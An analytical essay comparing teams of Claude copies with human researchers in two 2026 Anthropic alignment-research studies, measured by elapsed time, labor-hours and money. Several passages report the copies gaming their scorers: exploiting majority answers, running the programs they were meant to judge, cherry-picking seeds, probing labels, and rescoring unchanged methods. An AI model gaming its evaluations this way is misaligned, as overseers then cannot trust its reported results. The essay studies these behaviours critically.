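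The philosopher Toby Ord warns that trends in time horizons can mislead if costs rise faster than task length. Part of the apparent progress would then come from spending more per task, and the newest agents would become less competitive with people on cost.

AISI's results conflict on this risk. Across hacking and software tasks, AISI estimates that the tokens an agent needs grow with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If so, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. At a fixed price per token, the agent's cost relative to a person's would stay the same or fall by up to half. But AISI also writes that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. The step from a minute to an hour multiplies human time by sixty and tokens by roughly a thousand, which is hard to reconcile with the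 estimated power. By this rule of thumb, agents would become much more expensive relative to people as tasks got longer.

Raising the token limit can also waste money. Irregular measures cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the token limit rises, because more runs have time to finish. It then increases, because runs that have already made a fatal mistake keep using tokens.

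### Paying for every copy

The best argument for comparing at equal spending is that every extra copy then counts against the budget. In the earlier invented example, a half-hour AI run scores 0.6 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while a person scores 0.55 after eight hours. At $150 an hour, the person costs $1,200. The AI needs at least 24 runs for its best score to beat the person's on average, so it leads at equal spending only if each run costs $50 or less. At $60 a run, the budget pays for only 20 runs, and the person leads even if a thousand copies are available.

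METR prefers money to time as the basis for comparison because an AI company has to decide whether to spend its next dollar on researchers or agents. Converting an agent's spending into hours of human work is awkward when most of the money went on experiments.

But a comparison in dollars can soon go out of date. If a run in the example costs $60, $1,200 buys 20 runs, and the best of them scores 0.53 on average. At $40 a run, the same money buys 30 runs, and the best scores 0.57 on average. The price cut therefore moves the lead from the person to the AI, although neither has become better at the task. The result also depends on the wage, so the same person could win in one country and lose in another. Readers can redo the comparison later if the experimenter publishes the hours, tokens and GPU-hours as well as the prices.

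Matching on money also ignores how soon an answer arrives. Twenty-four half-hour runs at $50 each cost $1,200 whether they happen all at once or one after another. Compared with a person who takes eight hours, they finish seven and a half hours earlier if run all at once and four hours later if run in sequence.

Doing the runs in sequence can even cost less, because the experimenter can stop at the first success. As in the earlier example of checking, an experimenter who allows up to sixteen runs needs only about eight on average, which cost roughly $400 at $50 each. Sixteen parallel runs have the same chance of success but always cost $800. They finish in half an hour, while the sequential runs take about four hours on average and sometimes eight. A customer with a deadline that afternoon may be happy to pay the extra $400.

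## Two studies of automated researchers, counted in each way

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies that compared teams of Claude copies with human researchers. Both concerned alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and both give enough detail to compare the two sides by elapsed time, labor-hours and money. In the April study, the AI team leads by elapsed time and money, although it started from the human researchers' work. In the August study, which side leads on five of the seven problems depends on the measure used.

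### April: a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A small "teacher" model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a researcher has to train a larger "student" model on those labels to outperform the teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

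The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The nine copies then started work, each in its own workspace. They posted findings and code for one another to use, and each could send predictions to a scoring server any number of times. Nobody prescribed a workflow, because a fixed sequence of steps had made the copies do worse during development. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

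A person gave each copy a different research direction, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes the researchers as calling "very ambiguous and short". According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one copy's direction was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's was to reweight the training data. A team of nine copies without directions soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though it still reached almost three times the human score, which puts it a little under 0.69. Nine short instructions take a person a few minutes to write, so they add almost nothing to any count of hours, yet they may have added nearly 0.3 to the result. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one team of each kind.

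The copies also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer was usually right. On a programming task, one ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Others trained models with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, or worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions would have been a poor remedy, because Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed these tricks only at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the copies used their submissions more carefully.

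The copies could score their methods without limit and chose among them using the same test questions, so selection bias may also have inflated the 0.97. The researchers therefore tried the best method on the mathematics and programming tasks, adjusting its settings but not its design. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the human baseline was about half as high. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming result worse. Luck on the original questions therefore can't explain most of the lead, but methods that scored well on one task did not always score well on another.

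A test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results "vanished in production". The accounts differ on which method the researchers tested. Anthropic calls it the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 and list another at 0.93. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of reading the production model's preferences, and suspect that this was the problem. There is no evidence yet that the copies' methods can transfer to production models, though one failed attempt is only weak evidence that they cannot.

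### Recounting the April study

The published result doesn't include the researchers' hours or pay, so the table assumes eight-hour days and $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid the researchers in its August study.

| | Two researchers | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Elapsed time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Labor-hours | About 112 | 800 |
| Money | About $16,800, plus computing | About $18,000, including computing |

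By elapsed time, the AI team scored higher and finished two days sooner. Nine copies could have worked 1,080 hours in five days, and they were active for about three-quarters of that time. Some stopped before others.

The AI team used seven times as many labor-hours as the human researchers, but this ratio depends on how we count the humans' unattended experiments. If the researchers' machines had trained models day and night for the whole week, and those hours counted as they did in PaperBench, the human total could be as high as 336 hours. The copies' total would be only 2.4 times as large.

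An equal-labor comparison requires the AI team's score after 112 agent-hours, when each copy had worked for about twelve and a half hours. Wen and colleagues plot the team's progress but give numbers only for the start and the end. If the score had risen evenly from 0.23 to 0.97, it would have been 0.33 at that point. The actual score was probably higher, because such searches tend to gain most at the start. In the August study, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run.

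But the AI team could not have been behind at that point, because its curve begins at the human score. The copies started with the researchers' code for the baseline methods, and Anthropic describes their work as "five further days". Going from nothing to 0.97 took twelve days, 112 human hours, 800 agent-hours and roughly $35,000. The proper comparison would be with the score the same two researchers could reach in five more days, which nobody measured. The researchers had also been tuning known methods to set a baseline, while the copies were free to invent new ones. The result is good evidence that the copies could improve greatly on what they were given, but it provides little evidence on whether they achieve more per hour than people.

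The human and AI efforts come closest to equal when measured in money, apparently by accident. At $22.50 per agent-hour, the researchers' estimated wages would have paid for about 750 of the 800 agent-hours. At half the wage, their pay would have covered about 370 agent-hours, less than half the run.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of copies could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But the 800 agent-hours used on this problem, divided evenly among a thousand copies, would give each copy only 48 minutes, and a single training run could take up to two hours. Many of the copies' experiments also built on earlier results, so the parallelization exponent for this work is probably well below 1.

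### August: thirty human ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested ten common faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and weakness to jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

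Four other agents first compiled a survey of published methods. Each copy then read the survey and the team's results, chose a method and wrote a short description of it. Once a monitoring agent had approved the code, the copy trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 graphics card and sent it to a separate evaluator. The copy then started again in a fresh session, with notes on its earlier attempts. Each team worked until its scores stopped rising, for at most 48 hours of clock time, and tried between 44 and 221 methods.

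The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%. If it closed none of the last gap, it would score zero. Methods also scored zero if they significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

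The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and had up to eight hours for each idea. Each submission described a training method in writing. Chen and colleagues turned it into code, trained the model three times and scored the results. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas.

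The AI teams closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The team's best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which there were human ideas. The winning methods also improved on the untrained models in tests the copies had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic reports that AI researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, about a fourfold difference. This comparison makes the AI lead look much larger than it was, because the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The best AI method in the main run closed 82%, which Anthropic describes as 20% better than the best human proposal. That implies the best human proposal closed about 68%.

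### Recounting the August study

On average, an AI team passed the best human idea 6.4 hours after the team's own first idea. These are elapsed hours for the whole team, so five copies used up to 32 agent-hours. Thirty ideas at eight hours each, spread over seven problems, come to at most 34 human hours per problem. The two averages are almost equal, but the individual problems differ widely:

| Problem | Human ideas | Human hours, at most | Elapsed hours until the AI passed the best idea | Agent-hours, at most |
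|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 56 | 14.5 | 72.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 48 | 9.7 | 48.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 32 | 7.4 | 37 |
| Social bias | 4 | 32 | 6.7 | 33.5 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 8 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 24 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 40 | 0.0 | 0 |

(Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads.) The choice of what to hold equal decides who leads:

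| What both sides get | Problems where the AI leads | Problems where people lead |
|---|---|---|
| Eight elapsed hours | 5 | 2 |
| The same labor-hours | 2 | 5 |
| The same money | 7 | 0 |

People lead on deception by only half an hour of labor, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The average also depends heavily on reward hacking, where the AI team's first method was enough. On the other six problems combined, the AI teams used up to 223 agent-hours and people used at most 200 hours.

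Comparing costs gives a much clearer result. Chen and colleagues estimate that a copy costs about $4 an hour, while they paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, 32 agent-hours cost $128 and 34 human hours cost about $5,100, a 40-fold difference. But the $4 covers only model use, not the hardware each copy needed for its experiments. At the April study's price of $22 an hour, which includes training, 32 agent-hours would cost about $700, a seventh of the human figure. The AI keeps its lead on all seven problems as long as an agent-hour costs less than about $69.

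The human hours are upper limits. If people used half their allowance, prompt injection would also take them fewer labor-hours than it took the AI (12 against 14). The AI would still be cheaper on every problem at $22 per agent-hour.

The recorded times leave out part of the work on both sides. The figure of 0.0 hours for reward hacking can't include the half-hour of training that every method needed, so the AI time excludes at least the work of making the first method. It also excludes the survey. Adding 36 minutes to the AI time for sycophancy would push it past eight hours and reduce the AI's lead by elapsed time to four problems against three. The human time ends when the description is finished, so it excludes the programming and training that Chen and colleagues did afterwards, whereas the copies did their own programming and training within the recorded time. These omissions favour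 opposite sides, so either side could be ahead where the results are close.

The AI won on social bias, power seeking and reward hacking, where no human idea scored above zero once the check for lost abilities applied. On the other four problems, the AI teams needed 8.6 hours on average, or up to 43 agent-hours, compared with at most 40 human hours.

### Why equal hours were not equal chances

The scores of zero arose partly because people could not test anything. A researcher who saw that a method had damaged the model's arithmetic could have weakened the method and tried again, as the copies did. The deception team tried 163 methods in at most 48 hours. If it worked at an even pace, it tried more than 30 methods before it passed the best of six untested human ideas. The copies' hours therefore included experiments and feedback that the people's hours lacked. Chen and colleagues say this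 is why they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labor in which AI finds promising methods and people refine them.

They also warn that the AI's score is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. A separate test suggests that much of the final rise in the score may have had little value. A model holds conversations designed to bring out the fault and scores the result from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. On both problems, a middling method brought nearly all the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods per problem, so they can't rule out slow gains near the top of the ranking.

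Some copies deliberately exploited the noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the copy rescored an unchanged method in the hope of a better result. One copy called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported winner.

### How much human guidance added

In the August study, human ideas did not help the AI teams. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from a human idea with 30 in which the AI team chose its own direction, and the scores were similar. At eight hours and $150 an hour, each human idea could add $1,200 to the cost of a run.

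Every team read the same published research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

Varied starting points didn't help either. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea and seven in which each copy had a different idea. The varied teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

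This seems to contradict the April study, where varied directions helped a lot. The August test is the stronger experiment, with seven teams of each kind instead of one, but its copies received detailed proposals instead of the vague directions used in April. Wen and colleagues had also found in early trials that starting from a pool of specific ideas worked much worse than vague directions, although Claude had written the ideas in those trials. The April and August studies also used different models and problems, so they don't show whether vague directions would help a newer model.

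Sharing results may matter more than the starting point. Five copies working on sycophancy reached a best score of 23.3% when they could see one another's results and 17.1% when they could not. This compares one run of each kind, and repeated runs differed by more than this gap, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Bigger runs, and a second try at a production model

Chen and colleagues also ran twelve copies for a week on each of two larger models, to improve ten safety measures at once. Each copy had eight H100 graphics cards for its experiments, so a full week on one model comes to 2,016 agent-hours and about 16,000 GPU-hours. On the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, the winning method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. Counting the whole week would nearly double the labor attributed to that method. But the researchers could not have known when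 to stop, so anyone planning such a run has to budget for more hours than the winning method took.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the failed transfer in April, probably in part because the search took place on the production model. The trial still isn't an equal-time comparison with Anthropic's staff, because the released model's training was meant to do much more than fix these ten faults.

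### What holds under every count

Of the seven problems in the August study, prompt injection is the only one where the AI passed a working human idea sooner, with less labor and for less money. The labor result holds only if people used more than 14 of their 24 hours. The AI also leads on reward hacking under every count, but only against human ideas that scored zero. The finding that the AI passed the best human ideas in "6.4 hours" therefore holds for a team's elapsed time, but it doesn't establish that one copy gets more done in an hour than one researcher.

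The cost advantage in August is much more robust, because it would remain even if an agent-hour cost five times as much and the human hours were halved. In April the costs were nearly equal, and the notable result is the size of the improvement. Under any count, nine copies raised the score from 0.23 to 0.97 in less than a week, on a problem that Anthropic had chosen because it was unusually easy to automate.
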